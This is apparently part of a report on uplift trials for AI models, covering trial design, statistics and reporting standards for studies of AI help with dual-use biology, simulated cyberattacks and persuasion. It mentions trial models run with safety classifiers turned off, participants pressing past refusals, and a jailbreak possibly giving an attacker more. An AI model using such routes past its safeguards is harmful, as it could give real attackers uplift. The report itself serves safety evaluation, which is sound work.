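AI can also help novices without bringing them up to expert level. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3 percent, below the experts' 32.5 percent but better than novices who had only the internet. A developer who reported only the comparison with experts would have hidden this uplift.

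An uplift trial can't replace the comparison with experts either, because it measures what current users get out of a model, which may be much less than the model can do. On the same molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2 percent. Uplift could rise without any change to the models if users learned to rely on them more or gave them the whole task. A high score compared with experts is therefore an early warning of uplift, but AISI reports that models are rapidly surpassing expert baselines, so this warning is becoming less useful.

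### How to design an uplift trial

Most uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, so that on average the groups differ only in their access to the model. The result still depends on several choices.

| Choice | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|
| Participants | People in the threat model may gain more or less from AI than the participants do |
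| What the control group may use | Taking away ordinary resources exaggerates uplift, while secret use of AI hides it |
| Task | If nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, the groups will look alike |
| Outcome | Counting only complete success misses partial progress |
| Length | A short trial gives participants little time to learn from mistakes |
| Training in using the model | Untrained users may get less help than the model could give |

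The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. This makes the choice of participants especially important, since a trial with students is weak evidence about a trained chemist who wants to work with pathogens.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answers. They measure uplift as a ratio:

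U = performance with the model / performance without it

If 2 percent of people succeed without the model and 10 percent succeed with it, U is 5. If nobody succeeds without it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, an infinite U can be misleading. If one of 77 people succeeds with the model and none of 76 without it, the true success rate without the model could still be almost 4 percent. Like any relative measure, U doesn't show the absolute size of the change, so researchers should publish both success rates alongside it.

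### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and 76 to a control group.

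The control group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group.

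Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody gave them instructions for the experiments or taught them to use the equipment, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus.

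| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The difference on the main outcome could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.759). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rate narrowly missed significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and was significant among those with good attendance (P = 0.025), but the second comparison is less reliable because access to AI could affect who keeps attending.

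Success rates also don't count partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Multiplying this ratio across tasks would overstate the effect, because the same model estimates that AI made success on the whole core sequence only 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35).

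Several factors may explain why such capable models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed the result.

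### What a null result can rule out

The trial had a superiority design, so it tested whether AI increased success. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no increase, but they may also be compatible with a dangerous increase.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the success rate seen in the control group, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

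A better model for a safety claim is the non-inferiority trial, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In an uplift trial, the developer or regulator would first decide on the largest acceptable uplift. The trial would support a claim of safety only if

upper end of the interval for uplift < largest acceptable uplift

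Hong and colleagues' 95 percent interval for uplift on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The post-hoc estimate for a typical task happens to have the same upper end.) If 66 of every 1,000 novices could complete the core tasks without AI, as in the control group, a 2.62-fold uplift would raise that to about 172. The data do not rule this out, although the AI group did slightly worse than the control group.

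The trial would have passed with a limit of 3 and failed with a limit of 2. It would still have failed at 2 using the one-sided 95 percent confidence bound common in non-inferiority tests, which is about 2.2 here. But Hong and colleagues did not set a limit beforehand, so the trial neither passed nor failed.

Vaccaro and colleagues likewise want researchers to replace claims of "no significant difference" with tests against limits fixed in advance. They also want trials to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and they give a fivefold increase as an example. A fivefold limit would be lenient for a task like this one, since AI could raise the number of successful novices from 66 to almost 330 per 1,000 without reaching it.

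A stricter limit requires a larger trial. Suppose AI has no effect and 6.6 percent of people succeed in each group. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that uplift is below 2, researchers would need roughly 365 people per group, for a total nearly five times that of Hong and colleagues' trial. If 30 percent succeeded, about 60 per group would be enough. An easier task therefore needs far fewer participants, but it may leave out the steps that stop most novices.

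Even a trial that met its limit would support a claim only about the tasks it included. Hong and colleagues did not ask participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Trials at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger uplift, although their participants used models from about the same period. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy with AI was about 3.4 times as high as without it.

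The study had only 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience mostly did one task each. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but so few people can't represent the full range of novices.

One exception was a virology design task in which the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that described the method. The AI group scored 53.4 percent and the control group 58.2 percent, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which AI does well. If so, some of the uplift in other tasks may have come from AI's help with that search. This explanation is tentative because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology task.

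The contrast with the laboratory trial is plausible if AI helps more with finding and applying information than with physical work. More laboratory evidence would help, but Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and as small, short or both. One of these, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory called *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared employees who had an AI reasoning model with others who had only the internet.

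AISI commissioned a cybersecurity trial from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to complete three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants AI chatbots from 2025. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks provided little information about uplift.

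Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those participants needed at least three follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured uplift with some safeguards in place, and an attacker who knew a good jailbreak might have gained more.

### How quickly the results date

RAND's results were out of date within weeks of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, using two Claude models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the people in the original trial had up to eight hours. The total cost was less than $20, and the prompts were simple and contained no real cybersecurity knowledge.

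The researchers ran the agent themselves and had no control group, so this was not another uplift trial. Their conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a reasonable one given how little help the agent needed. One model also used progress that a different model had left on a target, so not every success was fully independent. As in many such tests, the targets had no active defenders.

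The retest still shows why an uplift result needs a date and a description of how people used the model. The original participants had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out. An agent can do most of that work, so a user's lack of skill matters much less. The laboratory trial's results may become outdated more slowly because somebody still has to handle the cells, but the models it used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues expect novices to get better at using AI.

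Large human trials can take months, so nobody can repeat them for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using an equation fitted to past trials, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a limit. This would save a lot of time if benchmark scores and uplift had a stable relationship. The gap between virology scores and laboratory results is a reason to doubt that they do, and an equation fitted to trials of people using chatbots could badly underestimate what people can do with agents. Developers should repeat the human trial when the way people use models changes, even if benchmark scores have barely moved.

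### Persuasion and the experts AI could replace

Some people would use a model to replace skilled workers rather than to improve their own work. For example, a political campaign could have a chatbot write to voters in place of its staff. In these cases, the best comparison is between the model and the people it would replace.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and other institutions, reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. It was published in June 2026 and later revised. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group had an unrelated chat with an AI system.

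| AI compared with | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An unrelated chat | About 13 |
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

Each row suits a different threat model. A campaign that could otherwise hire elite debaters would gain about 5 points per conversation from AI, while someone with no staff would gain about 13. These figures exclude AI's advantage in speed and cost.

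The expert debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the issues, were paid for research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. In comparisons within each experiment, the coaching reduced AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The researchers also limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it reply as slowly as they did. Its lead over the coached debaters then fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This null result is much more informative than the one from the biology laboratory, because it rules out any advantage much above 1.6 points. It suggests that most of the AI's advantage came from giving people more information more quickly. But a real campaign would have no reason to accept such limits, so a safety claim should use the result for the unrestricted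 system.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining gap of 1.5 points is a better measure of the AI's advantage than the ratio of almost five to one, because the human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were volunteers in online surveys, and people who would not choose to have such conversations might respond differently.

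### Which people to compare with

Setting a higher human standard can make an evaluation less cautious. Better experts make it easier for a model to count as "below expert level", so a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by recruiting the best specialists in the world. A result "above the human average" may sound alarming but mean little if the average person knows nothing about the subject.

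For a claim about uplift, the control group should resemble the people in the threat model and have the resources those people would have without the AI model. A claim that the model can replace skilled workers should be tested against the best workers the attacker could otherwise hire. World-leading specialists are the right standard when the danger threshold refers to them, as Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons does. Typical people are a useful comparison for claims about everyday use, such as whether a chatbot gives better health advice than its users could find themselves.

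A group's average can also hide how well its strongest members perform. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates, which covered 275 people, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average to reduce the influence of luck. Without this adjustment, a few people appeared to beat the AI, but no more than chance would explain.

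Testers also have to give people a fair chance to do well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. Novices using AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, but the experts might have done better with more time.

### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison with people only if they know who those people were and how they were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard does not cover the quality of the tests themselves.

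STREAM asks developers who use a human baseline to describe the participants and how testers recruited them, give statistics on their performance, explain any differences between their test and the model's, and describe how testers got them to perform well. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one was unsuitable or impractical and to provide another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025) on model reports that claim scores "above human average" without clearly defining the level of expertise behind that average.

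Under STREAM, a report should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would disprove the report's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. For an uplift trial, the natural way to meet this requirement is to publish the largest acceptable uplift before recruiting participants.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. Those reports are now old, and a developer could easily fix many of the omissions by using STREAM as a checklist.

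The first version of STREAM is mainly for benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. A report on an uplift trial should also state the number of people and successes in each group, the uncertainty interval for the uplift, how many people dropped out, what the control group could use, how much training participants received, and which models and safeguards were in place. Hong and colleagues published the number of successes in each group, so a regulator can check the result against a stricter limit without relying on their conclusion.
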